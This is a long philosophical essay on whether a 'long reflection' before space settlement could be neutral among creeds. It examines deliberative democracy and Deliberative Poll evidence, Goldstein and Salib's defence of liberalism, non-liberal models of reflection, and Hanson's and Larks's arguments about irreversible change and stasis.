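Removing the limits wouldn't be neutral either. At 2% a year for 1,000 years, 10 million people would become about four quadrillion if there were room, and the other two communities would probably lose their land. Whether the regime is neutral in its effects depends on the baseline. It greatly benefits the ascetics and inquirers compared with an open race, but if the baseline is a world in which each community does as it likes on its own territory, the limit on births is an imposition that only one community feels.

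The rules look better by the test of justification, though not perfect. An official could tell all three communities that nobody should take the stars while humanity is still undecided about what to do with them, much as heirs leave an estate alone until a court has settled the will. The inquirers will accept this, and the ascetics probably will too, since they lose nothing by waiting. But the growing community believes that God has already settled the matter, so an argument that starts from shared uncertainty gives it no reason to wait.

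The official could offer the growing community a truce instead. If all three race for the stars, any of them might lose everything, so each is safer if nobody starts. This argument doesn't appeal to anyone's values, but it works only on people who think they might lose. A community strong enough to win could refuse, so the truce favors the strong even though it is neutral between creeds. Rawls wanted to keep such bargains out of his theory because their terms depend on who can threaten whom.

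### How the setting shapes the conclusions

Rules might also affect what people come to believe, not only how well they can live by their existing beliefs. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a comfortable retreat where a person with expert help and unlimited time works out what to value while the outside world stands still. Gloor points out that the retreat has no urgent moral causes, such as poor people to help or factory farms to close.

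This could change the result because, as the writer Nate Soares has argued, real devotion to improving the world often begins in something like desperation, when a person sees more terrible problems than they could deal with in a lifetime. Someone reflecting in the retreat might never feel this desperation. Gloor compares their state of mind to that of a person finally writing the novel they always wanted to write.

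Other features of the setting could matter as much. Years alone might make a person lonely and bored, but companions would influence the person's values, since people tend to sympathise with the values of those they love. The order in which someone hears two arguments can affect which one they find persuasive. Gloor also cites Wei Dai's observation that much human debate is linked to competition for resources and status. Without that competition, people might think more honestly, or they might adopt extreme values they could never live by in ordinary life.

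Gloor's retreat is an idealised case for a single person. A long reflection would be less strange, because people would still fall ill, raise children and quarrel with their neighbours. But advocates of a long reflection want a society free of its most urgent problems, so the worry still applies in a weaker form.

Each policy a long reflection could adopt on factory farming would give people a different experience from which to form their values. If the regime abolishes factory farming at the start, it settles a moral question before the reflection begins, and later generations will know the farms only from history books. If it leaves the farms open so that people can see what is at stake, animals will suffer for centuries to improve the debate. Leaving the matter to each country would avoid imposing one answer, but it would still mean deciding that countries may settle the treatment of animals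 for themselves.

The advocates could reply that some settings are better for finding the truth. People think badly when they are hungry or afraid, and a judge who has just lost a child in a car crash shouldn't try a case of dangerous driving. That seems right, and if there are moral truths, a calm setting might help people see them and would bias them no more than good light biases a reader. But people would need some idea of what moral insight looks like before they could tell which setting helps. Gloor, who doubts that there are moral truths, expects that people would have to make judgement calls about the setting. He asks why someone fit to make those calls in advance wouldn't be fit to form other moral convictions in advance.

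A partial remedy is to use several settings. Some communities could reflect in comfort and others amid pressing problems, with and without competition. A conclusion they all reached would be less likely to be a product of any one setting, and if they disagreed, people would at least learn that the setting mattered. MacAskill's wish for cultural diversity supports something like this. The problem remains, though, because somebody has to choose the settings and decide what to do when the results conflict.

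### Is "less partial than the alternatives" enough?

A long reflection cannot be neutral in its effects, and neither can any set of laws. It can be neutral in its aims, provided that the founders really aren't trying to promote one creed. Reducing catastrophic risk and avoiding ruinous wars can be justified neutrally, with few exceptions. It is doubtful that abundance and technology can be. The long wait and the encouragement of reflection can be justified neutrally only among people who already think they might be wrong about what matters.

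Patten accepts that the case for neutrality rests on values that are not themselves neutral. He compares it to a constitution that protects all speech equally because its framers believe, as Mill did, that free debate reveals the truth. In his own account, the state has reason to be neutral because people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they actually hold. He admits that this is a particular liberal value, so an objection like Nagel's doesn't undermine his account. MacAskill could similarly admit that the regime rests on the belief that present moral views are probably mistaken, and then defend that belief against people who reject it. But he would have to stop presenting the regime as something that everyone already has reason to want.

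Patten also limits who can demand neutrality. A community that wants to conquer its neighbours can't complain that the state fails to accommodate it, since doing so would deny the neighbours the chance to pursue their own aims. A community that only wants more children does have a claim to fair treatment, although other important considerations can outweigh it. Patten would allow a rule that burdens a religious commitment only if the rule is the least burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal.

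By that standard, the advocates may fairly say that a reflection regime is less partial than rule by a single creed, which is a good reason to prefer it if those are the only options. This is a weaker reason to prefer the regime to an open race, because the growing community would say that the race is fairer, and comparing effects won't settle who is right. It also doesn't excuse burdens that the regime could avoid. If large habitats orbiting the Sun would leave the question of other stars just as open, the regime should let the growing community build them and raise its population limit to match. The regime could also reserve a share of the stars for that community to use later. The community's descendants might think this a reasonable bargain, but a believer who dies in year 500 of the reflection would get nothing from it.

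## Is it too liberal, or not liberal enough?

The growing community in the last example objected to limits on what it could do. Other people would object to how a reflection regime expects them to think, since it seems to want citizens who enjoy debate and change their minds when they lose an argument. Defenders of markets and democracy have the opposite complaint, that the regime would have to suspend freedoms it claims to admire. Both criticisms could be right, because a regime could expect people to have a liberal character while denying them liberal freedoms.

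### Closed minds in an open society

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill contrasts narrow-minded and unreflective values with "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" ones. He would rather avoid lock-in, but if some values will be locked in anyway, he wants people to push for the open-minded kind. Schliesser distinguishes between preserving many values and tolerating closed-minded people. That distinction matters here because a society can preserve many creeds and still expect every believer to treat their own as a hypothesis.

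Valuing variety and encouraging reflection can support opposite policies toward the Old Order Amish. The Amish end formal schooling at about fourteen, partly because they fear what high school would do to their children's faith, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that they could. A regime that wanted only variety would welcome them. But Forethought's viatopia essay also favors encouraging people to reflect, which is a reason to keep the children in school.

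Schliesser expects such conflicts to have political consequences. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that people's basic interest is in not being forced to serve ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own ends. Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that it is very bad to be implicated in such ends. When a policy offends people's conscience, they become indignant and resist. He expects many people to react this way to MacAskill's views on human enhancement. He also finds it odd that the book doesn't seem to use the word "conscience", since its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery, and Benjamin Lay, one of the campaigners, appealed to conscience in his writing.

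Lay supports Schliesser's case in another way. He had made up his mind about slavery, he was right, and his fellow Quakers found him so unbearable that they expelled him. A regime that treated unwillingness to reconsider as a defect would have faulted the person who was furthest ahead on the question.

A regime based on conscience assumes less than one based on personal autonomy, so more people could accept it, but it would also protect less. Many slaveholders had clear consciences, and an Amish parent's conscience doesn't settle what the child is owed. A regime that promised only not to force people to pursue ends they find repugnant would also have no reason to encourage reflection.

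MacAskill could reply that a long reflection doesn't need everybody to reflect, any more than medicine needs everybody to do research. It needs enough people who do, and some protection for them. Society could leave the closed-minded alone until it had to decide about the stars, when they would have a vote like anyone else. This reply would answer much of Schliesser's objection, but MacAskill would have to stop treating open-mindedness as something the whole society should be taught.

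### Who wins an argument

MacAskill's wish for better arguments to win is close to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of "the unforced force of the better argument". Habermas and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen are leading theorists of deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions are legitimate if free and equal citizens could agree to them after reasoned discussion.

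The political scientist Lynn Sanders attacked this view in "Against Deliberation" (1997). She argued that some people are better at putting what they want into calm, general reasons, and that listeners take some people more seriously whatever they say. In the United States, both groups tend to be white, male and well educated. A procedure that rewards such reasons therefore gives more power to people who already have it. Sanders preferred testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to present it as a proposal for the common good. The political philosopher Iris Young also thought that the norms of deliberation favour formal and general speech, and wanted discussion to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

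The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, arguing that every consensus excludes somebody and that calling it rational hides the exclusion. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who keep fighting under common rules and don't expect the conflict to end. If Mouffe is right, Ord's hope for a lasting consensus on the best future is a mistake, because the people who lost would also be told they had been unreasonable.

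Cohen's ideal procedure answers part of this criticism. All participants have equal standing, anyone may raise an issue or criticise a proposal, and if they cannot agree after discussion, they vote. Sanders and Young largely complain that real discussions fall short of that equality, and better rules might help. Habermas argues, more ambitiously, that people who give reasons against reasoned discussion are already relying on it. But this reply works only on people who argue, because a monk who declines to join the debate and goes back to his prayers does not contradict himself.

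Some critics suspect the organisers as well as the method. The American judge Richard Posner saw the deliberative democracy movement as "a power grab by the articulate class". From the left, the economist Dean Baker dismissed a series of 2010 public forums on the US budget as propaganda and pointed to a conservative funder. If either suspicion were right, deliberation should consistently shift opinions in one direction, and researchers can check for such a shift.

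### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

Most of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and survey them again after they have talked in small groups and questioned experts, usually over a weekend.

Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, collected 65 survey statements from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how far each statement expressed five values. The researchers then compared these ratings with each statement's change in support, measured in percentage points (a rise from 36% to 51% scored plus 15).

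Support did not shift consistently toward liberal or conservative statements, in the American sense. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Support shifted weakly toward cosmopolitan (0.21), egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist (0.11) statements, and did not shift significantly on sustainability. Among the 25 statements about matters of fact, the correlations were much stronger for cosmopolitanism (0.43) and collectivism (0.53).

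These figures call for caution. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how opinions moved. The paper gives a 9% probability that the collectivist result would arise by chance, but for a correlation of 0.11 among 65 statements that probability should be about 19%. The website that supplied the data listed only statements on which opinion had changed significantly, so the study leaves out the rest. The researchers also decided to separate out factual statements only after seeing their first results. Gastil and colleagues offered the study mainly to demonstrate a method.

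A larger sample also wouldn't show whether a consistent drift came from bias or from learning. One of the factual statements was that free trade, on the whole, means more jobs. If that is true, people who come to believe it have learned something, and a process that left their views unchanged would be worse. If it is false, the briefing papers or the experts may have misled them. Only someone who already knows the right answer can tell which happened. Economists can at least look for the answer on trade and jobs, but the value of a galaxy is what the reflection is supposed to find out.

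Later polls partly support the cosmopolitan result. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a weekend in Dallas in September 2019 at which 526 registered voters discussed 47 proposals, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without meeting. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democratic support for that protection rose from 89% to 95%. On four of the five most polarised immigration proposals, both parties moved toward openness. Participants in a 2009 poll across the European Union also became somewhat more open to immigration.

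Stanford News (2021) reported the Dallas results as a success against polarisation because the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals. The parties did move closer, but someone who wants less immigration might notice that on that subject they mostly did so by moving left. The environmental results were more mixed. Republicans became more supportive of the Paris climate agreement, Democrats became less supportive of requiring all vehicles to produce no carbon emissions, and neither party moved toward a Green New Deal. Deliberation doesn't seem to push people left on everything.

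Sanders's claim that privileged people speak more in deliberation has found more support than her worry that they sway the group. Kim, in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, studied transcripts of an online poll of young Americans in 2021. Men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, and white and highly educated participants also spoke more. Yet groups moved toward the starting views of their advantaged members only 48% to 58% of the time, depending on how Kim defined advantage, which is close to chance. Most of the participants were students, and they weren't a representative sample. But in pooled results from 21 other Deliberative Polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, the figure was slightly below half.

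That measure would miss a bias that affects everyone alike. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, suggest checking whether deliberation changes the order of participants' opinions. If five people each become two points more favourable to immigration, their order stays the same, and the format may have shifted them all. If the order changes, people have responded differently to what they heard. The test isn't decisive, though, because one surprising fact could also move all five equally.

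Organisers can do something about unequal standing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a poll whose organisers held regional discussions to help write the questions. Policy positions differed more in small groups with Indigenous members than in groups without them, and the organisers concluded that a critical mass of people with little power improves a discussion. This supports Young, but it also means whoever assigns people to groups can affect what the groups think.

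The format may also appeal to one side of politics more than the other. Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined which governing parties had commissioned such assemblies in Europe over four decades. They found that ideology was only weakly related to which parties commissioned assemblies, but more strongly related to how parties designed them. According to a summary of the study, *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, parties left of centre are more likely to run the better ones. If that continued, conservatives might reasonably see a world organised around deliberation as the left's project.

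A weekend of deliberation is a poor model for a reflection lasting ten thousand years. Longer discussion seems to help. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), a comparison of 22 assemblies, associates better reasoning with early group-building combined with prolonged deliberation. But according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, the Dallas participants eventually went back to their old views. If better judgement lasts only as long as the special setting, a long reflection would have to keep people in that setting, and the setting's influence on them would matter even more.

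### The case for liberalism forever

*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, makes the opposite criticism. They argue that liberalism, by which they mean market economies that people govern democratically, is the best way to run even a future with very capable AI, explosive growth and settlements across space. They compare writers such as MacAskill to Marx, who noticed real problems in early industrial society, projected them forward and predicted a crisis. In their view, Marx failed to see how liberal institutions would respond, for example by creating welfare states.

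They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would still hold. Markets draw out knowledge that people can't easily put into words. A nurse may not know what extra pay would make night shifts worthwhile until a hospital makes an offer. An AI planner could process more data than any ministry, but it would still need the offers and choices that produce the data. Markets also reward invention. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and taxes and transfers can deal with inequality.

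Real markets fall short of those conditions, but Goldstein and Salib expect some of the failures to shrink. AI could make contracts cheaper to write and check, and people who expect to live for thousands of years have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib are not very worried that whoever reaches space resources first will keep them. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They think clear property rights in medium-sized holdings, even on a first-come basis, would do better than common ownership or an equal share for everyone.

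Their arguments for democracy are partly about rulers' incentives. A dictator can stay in power by giving money and privileges to a few generals. A leader who needs the support of half the electorate can't afford that many gifts, so roads, schools and research become the cheaper way to keep power. Democracy also makes promises believable. If the rich offer to share their wealth only because they fear a revolt, the poor will expect them to stop when the fear passes. The right to vote is hard to take back, so it gives the poor more reason to believe the sharing will continue.

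One of the usual arguments for democracy is that large electorates pool scattered information, which will matter less once technology makes individual predictions very accurate. The argument from error correction gets stronger. Voters don't have to know the best policy in advance if they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people in charge, and this ability is more valuable when the range of possible futures is wide. Democracy also lets groups with different values bargain, while rights protect the losers.

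Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to the fear that people will lose control once machines do most of the work. Voters losing their wages would demand redistribution. Redistribution would give them money to spend, so the economy would still serve them as customers. A state that taxed privately owned AI would also still depend on the owners' cooperation.

### Faint-hearted liberals

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning both sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

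Goldstein and Salib's objection to viatopia uses the 50% threshold in MacAskill's formal definition. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum and an 80% chance of producing one worth nothing. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of reaching a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's view supports.

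MacAskill could answer that he defined a goal, not a rule for which risks to take to reach it. Nobody has to accept a worse gamble because it might cross a threshold. He does call viatopia a "north star" in his essay, which makes the two easy to confuse, but he can say that people should choose the option with the higher expected value.

If they do, though, the example is awkward for Goldstein and Salib, who also favour whichever institutions will probably produce the most value. On their figures, a coup with a better than 90% chance of success would beat democracy. If liberalism achieves only 15% of the maximum, a scenario they also consider, the coup would need only a little over 30%. They could reply that nobody should ever believe their own coup has such odds, which seems right. But then their defence of democracy depends on human overconfidence as much as on expected value, and MacAskill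 can use the same defence.

They offer three readings of the long reflection and find each one unsatisfactory:

- **A protected period.** Liberal societies grow. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale transforms a society. People could spend those 200 years preparing for the change only if somebody prevented it in the meantime.
- **Ordinary liberal life.** Liberal societies have been debating what is valuable for centuries. If that is the long reflection, it has already begun, and its advocates are proposing nothing new.
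- **Reflection by AI.** A superintelligence might do millions of years of thinking in an hour. Forcing people to obey its conclusions would be illiberal, but if it could only argue for them in public, it might persuade hardly anyone.

The objection to a protected period is strong if the period freezes the economy, but weaker if it only bans a few irreversible acts. Liberal democracies already forbid some things that people would pay for, and dozens of countries have agreed not to mine Antarctica. Goldstein and Salib want democratic governments to correct market failures, and it looks like a very large market failure when someone permanently closes off other people's options without compensating them. An elected parliament could ban such acts and remain liberal, though it would be harder to justify applying the ban to people who had never voted for the parliament.

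Such a ban also answers the charge that the proposal adds nothing, because ordinary liberal life has no rule against settling other stars while people are still arguing about them. On AI, MacAskill had already chosen the liberal option in 2018, when he said machines should supply arguments and people should judge. Goldstein and Salib may be too pessimistic about the effect of such arguments. If one weekend of discussion could cut Republican support for a refugee policy by 31 points, a patient AI adviser with better arguments might change many minds. It could also manipulate people, who would need some way to tell manipulation from honest argument.

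### Mistakes that voters can't reach

Goldstein and Salib do not assume that every mistake is reversible. They think that the worst kind of lock-in would require a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent one. Schliesser (2022) shares some of their doubts in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calling it contentious that societies are malleable early in their history and rigid later.

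But a choice can be irreversible without anybody being in control. If a thousand rival companies each sent probes to a few galaxies, no company would dominate the others, but nobody could call the probes back. The United States could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because the company was within reach of its courts, but a court order to a settlement ten million light years away would take ten million years to arrive.

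Trade might not undo the result either. Suppose one society claims 90 galaxies and another claims ten, and each wants to fill as many as it can with people who live by its values. Goldstein and Salib rightly point out that the two could still gain from specialising, perhaps in engines and computers. If each gained 20%, they would have the equivalent of 108 galaxies and 12. Both would be better off, but the ratio would still be nine to one, as the race had left it. Goldstein and Salib nearly concede this when they write that with very cheap bargaining, allocation "becomes largely one of who starts with what".

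Their argument therefore depends on voters and courts still being able to correct the important mistakes. That may be a safe assumption for tax policy, and even for AI companies on Earth, but it is much less safe for the settlement of distant galaxies.

Goldstein and Salib's position also rests on the view that welfare consists of satisfying preferences. When economists prove that markets are efficient, they mean efficient at satisfying the preferences of people who can pay. Goldstein and Salib accept that if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure or friendship, markets could serve it badly and locking in bad values would be more worrying. They don't think moral progress is central to the case for liberalism, because selfish people can also make good trades.

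The historical errors that motivate the long reflection make this hard to accept. Enslaved people in the American South couldn't vote and had no money of their own, so the cotton market could run efficiently without reflecting what they wanted. Chickens are in the same position now. If a future economy contained ten billion people and a trillion digital workers who owned nothing, nobody could tell from prices alone whether it was a triumph or a disaster. Goldstein and Salib support legal rights for some AIs, but they leave open whether AIs have a wellbeing that matters morally. Somebody would have to settle that question before knowing whether the market was working.

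They are also prepared to entrench some values. Because AIs could reproduce easily and outnumber other voters, they suggest that the law might cap the AIs' share of the vote, limit their reproduction, or require each new AI to have "basic liberal values". They think many such rules should be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. This is MacAskill's lock-in paradox again, so they can't claim to be more neutral than he is. They do have the advantage that people have long experience with markets and elections but none with a long reflection.

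The liberals and the deliberative democrats share an assumption about moral debate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths and may die there with no followers, while an evangelist who preaches to everyone risks being persuaded in turn. They conclude that open exchange favours moral progress if it tends toward truth rather than toward whatever ideas spread most easily. The polling evidence can't settle whether it does. Goldstein and Salib also praise liberal institutions for forcing citizens to face other people's values in order to get anything done, but Schliesser's closed-minded citizen would resent exactly that.

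### A reflection that isn't liberal

People have reflected for centuries without liberal institutions. The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, argued over laws whose authority they all accepted, and recorded minority opinions so that a later court could rely on them. A religious long reflection could work similarly. Scholars trained in the faith would freely debate what it requires of people who can reach the stars, but nobody could dispute the faith itself, and the authorities might restrict preaching against it.

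Another possibility is rule by people chosen for their wisdom. The Chinese philosopher Jiang Qing has proposed a legislature with three houses, one made up of scholars of the Confucian classics. A reflection on this model might select its members by examination and by their record in lower office, and consult the public without being bound by its views. Organised deliberation can exist under such a government. Fishkin and colleagues note that interest in it has reached some authoritarian countries, and in 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo used a Deliberative Poll to choose public works, though officials still decided what the residents could deliberate about.

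A defender of liberal reflection can't answer critics who find it too liberal by saying that everyone has a right to choose their own values, or that open debate finds the truth, because those are the claims in dispute. The defender needs reasons that those critics already accept.

Rule by the wise has a selection problem. Examiners can't tell which candidates are morally wise unless they already know what the right answers look like, and if they know that, they hardly need the reflection. This objection is weaker against the religious version, whose scholars believe they know from revelation where to look for the answers.

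The believers have more reason to worry about corruption. Suppose that each generation brings a 1% chance that heretics or opportunists permanently capture the council. Over 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years, the council would have less than a 2% chance of staying faithful. Even an orthodox believer should therefore want the guardians to be removable by some means they don't control. Liberals also face the risk of capture, and they have long experience with such means, including elections and courts. But this argument only supports checks on rulers, which a church could provide for its own members while silencing everyone else.

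The best argument for the freedom of outsiders may be John Locke's. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he argued that force can't produce sincere belief, and that worship without it is worthless to God. Anyone whose religion values sincerity can accept this without becoming a liberal. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied that force can be useful indirectly, because it can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. A reflection regime that compelled the Amish to keep their children in school, so that the children would learn to question their values, would be relying on Proast's reasoning.

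## Must other change stop while people reflect?

Even a regime that left everyone's beliefs alone would have to stop people from acting irreversibly before the reflection ended. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that most irreversible change does not come from the few dramatic acts advocates usually picture, such as launching ships to other stars, and that preventing it would require holding back almost all other change too.

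### Change that nobody decides on

Hanson's argument runs like this:

1. People's small choices are correlated. What some families do affects what others expect and want, so millions of people move in the same direction.
2. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change so broad and deep that undoing it would cost an enormous amount, even if it is possible in principle.
3. Practically irreversible change is therefore common.
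4. So a regime that prevented it for centuries would have to impose stasis, a condition in which growth, expansion and other large social changes are deliberately held back.

Hanson adds that this would take far more coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

South Korea's falling fertility is a good example. The rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. The government encouraged smaller families from the 1960s, but it never aimed for a rate that low, and it has since spent more than 200 billion dollars trying to raise it. Couples married later and had fewer children because of jobs, rents and school fees, and because their friends were doing the same. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 0.72 a generation of 100 people has about 34 children and 12 grandchildren. To prevent this, a reflection regime would have had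 to spot the trend around 1970 and interfere in marriages, wages and housing.

Hanson has since made falling birth rates his main sign of what he calls cultural drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks the world has far fewer separate cultures than it once did, and that famine and war no longer weed out the ones that work badly. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports his forecast that population will fall, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and insular groups with many children will slowly take over. The forecast is bold, and demographers have often been wrong about birth rates. But if he is even partly right, banning a few dramatic acts wouldn't keep the future open, because the decision about the stars would pass to the descendants of whoever had the most children.

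An advocate can reply that Hanson has stretched the word "irreversible". South Korea could recover, though with great difficulty, but nobody could catch a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. Even the strict sense of the word covers too much, however. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, nobody can bring the language back, yet few people would halt a civilisation's development to prevent that. The advocate needs a test based on the stakes as well, so that it covers the probes but not the language. A choice might go on the list for delay only if nobody could undo it and it would settle how people use a large share of all the resources they will ever have.

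Hanson grants that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. So he and the advocates disagree largely about how many areas people could slow, and for how long.

### Does the list of delays stay short?

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought on improving the future contains the most detailed list of proposals so far. Those on space are narrow. New treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, except for verified scientific missions. Limits on claiming resources could take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

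His proposal that new laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed has a precedent in the satellite network Intelsat. Its founders set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. He finds temporary rules especially attractive for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. None of this would interfere with personal decisions such as whether to have a child.

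The list gets longer when MacAskill turns to the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Slowing it is attractive because that would delay many important decisions at once. He considers several ways to do this, including environmental regulations, international limits on how many chips and power stations countries build each year, and a requirement that humans supervise work done by robots. These would affect nearly every business. He says that many of his ideas will probably turn out to be misguided, so they hardly amount to a programme. But they do support Hanson's suspicion, because governments that can't delay a decision directly will be tempted to delay whatever brings it closer, and that could be almost anything.

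MacAskill's worry is about an economy that doubles every six months. Such an economy would be about a million times larger after ten years, while one that grows at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. If a limit on power stations slowed growth to 3% a year, people would still see as much change as their grandparents did. Goldstein and Salib object that a reflection would have to block even modest growth, but this kind of limit would allow it.

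The length of the reflection matters more. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rate grew by 3% a year, in about 300 years it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and in a little over 1,000 years it would match the whole output of the Sun. So a ban on using resources from space would limit growth within a few centuries, and a ban on settling other stars would limit it in about a millennium. People may learn to grow richer without using more energy, which would delay both limits, but Larks seems right that growth must reach them eventually.

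A short list therefore looks workable for a reflection of a century or two, but not for one of 10,000 years unless growth has stopped by itself. MacAskill thinks even the narrow measures on space are unlikely, and expects the world to start claiming resources there without waiting.

### Would people think worse if society stood still?

Larks argues that if a regime did achieve stasis, it would damage the thinking it was supposed to protect, partly because people would get less feedback from reality. A tribe with false beliefs about deer goes hungry, and a firm that misreads its customers loses money. One objection is that catching deer doesn't teach anyone right from wrong. Larks replies that some moral truths may depend on facts, as the value of autonomy might depend on what people do with their freedom, and that practical work trains habits of careful thought that philosophers can use.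 These habits don't always carry over, since Aristotle was a superb observer of animals but still defended slavery.

Larks also fears that ideas would spread because they were catchy. Larks uses Richard Dawkins's notion of a meme, an idea that spreads from person to person roughly as a gene spreads through a population. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them survive and prosper. That advantage would shrink with little war, a cap on population and no expansion. People could still choose ideas for good reasons, but ideas would also spread because they were fun to believe, made the believer look good, or helped a group demand resources and shame its opponents.

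Larks's example is that progressive dogmas took hold more firmly in universities than in business, because academics depend on their colleagues' opinions while most investors and employers care more about results. That is a contentious reading of recent history. Mathematicians also depend on their colleagues' opinions, but their subject does fine because anyone competent can check a proof. The trouble may be that some subjects have no reliable way to expose a mistake, and moral philosophy lacks one whether or not the economy is growing.

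MacAskill's rule against powerful people lying wouldn't help much here. Larks is thinking of subtler faults, like rerunning an analysis until it gives a welcome answer, or avoiding research that might upset one's colleagues.

Larks's last reason is political. While an economy grows, most people can become better off without taking anything from others. If growth stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people put less effort into producing things and more into political manoeuvring. Moral arguments are useful in such fights, but the people making them have already decided that they deserve more. A long reflection could therefore produce very little honest inquiry, despite a great deal of moral argument.

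History gives some evidence here, though no clean test. Japan's Tokugawa rulers severely restricted foreign trade and travel from the 1630s to the 1850s, and Larks knows of no great advance that resulted. This is too harsh. Seki Takakazu described determinants, a basic tool of algebra, in 1683, ten years before Leibniz wrote to a colleague about them. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, four decades before surgeons in Boston made ether famous. Merchants in Osaka were trading rice futures by 1730.

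The moral record is more mixed. Hereditary ranks lasted throughout the period, outcast groups didn't gain legal equality until 1871, and the authorities executed Christians. But people in this fairly static society did change their minds about something important. The historian Fabian Drixler has found that infanticide, once common in eastern Japan, declined from the end of the eighteenth century, when officials and moralists were campaigning against it.

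Japan is a weak test because its rulers wanted order rather than inquiry. In 1790 they forbade unorthodox teaching at the main Confucian academy in Edo, so censorship may explain whatever stagnation there was. The country also wasn't sealed, since Dutch and Chinese merchants kept trading at Nagasaki. Merchants in the Atlantic economies of the same two centuries had plenty of competition and feedback from reality, and they shipped more than ten million Africans into slavery because it was profitable. The movement to abolish the trade also grew up in those economies, so growth and commerce seem compatible with both terrible moral errors and their correction.

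There is more systematic evidence on how people's attitudes change when growth stops. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, the economist Benjamin Friedman links periods of stagnant or falling incomes in the United States with the rise of Jim Crow laws, the revival of the Ku Klux Klan and tight limits on immigration. His explanation is that people compare their income with both their own past income and their neighbours' income, and that they care less about the second comparison when most people are better off than before.

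Some of Friedman's cases fit his argument poorly. Average American incomes rose strongly over the 1920s, the decade of the Klan's revival. Friedman himself calls the Depression of the 1930s a major exception, because Americans responded by making their society more open and their democracy stronger. In Germany, the same slump helped bring the Nazis to power.

Davis and Knauss (2013), in *The moral consequences of economic growth*, tested the idea on 84 countries, using survey answers on a ten-point scale about whether the government should do more to provide for everyone. The answers were significantly related to changes in the growth rate, but not to the growth rate itself. When growth was one standard deviation further above its five-year average, support for government provision was 0.2 standard deviations higher, or about a fifth of a point.

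This result is less worrying for a long reflection than Friedman's theory. If people respond to changes in growth, the danger would come from the slowdown at the start, and a society that had stood still for a century might be no meaner than one that had grown steadily for as long. But the study had fewer than two observations per country on average, so it mostly compares countries with each other. And not everyone would count wanting a larger welfare state as moral improvement.

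A newer study comes closer to Larks's fear about fixed shares. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 people in the United States how far they thought one group's gains come at another's expense. They also analysed surveys from 72 countries that asked a similar question, and found that people whose countries had faster economic growth during the first 20 years of their lives were less likely to think this way. According to the American Economic Association's summary, younger Americans hold more zero-sum views than older ones, which the researchers attribute to slower growth during their childhoods. In a long stasis, everyone born after it began would grow up without economic growth.

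People who thought in zero-sum terms wanted tighter limits on immigration, but they also favoured more redistribution, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and African Americans. This is hard to reconcile with Friedman, who expects stagnation to make people less generous toward the poor. Zero-sum thinking also might not be a mistake in a static economy, where one person's gain would often be another's loss. So Larks is probably right that stasis would make people see politics as more of a fight over shares, but neither survey measured whether they would also argue less honestly.

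### What waiting costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He supposed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay means that about a hundred trillion possible people never live. If computers could run human minds, the number would be around 10^29 per second.

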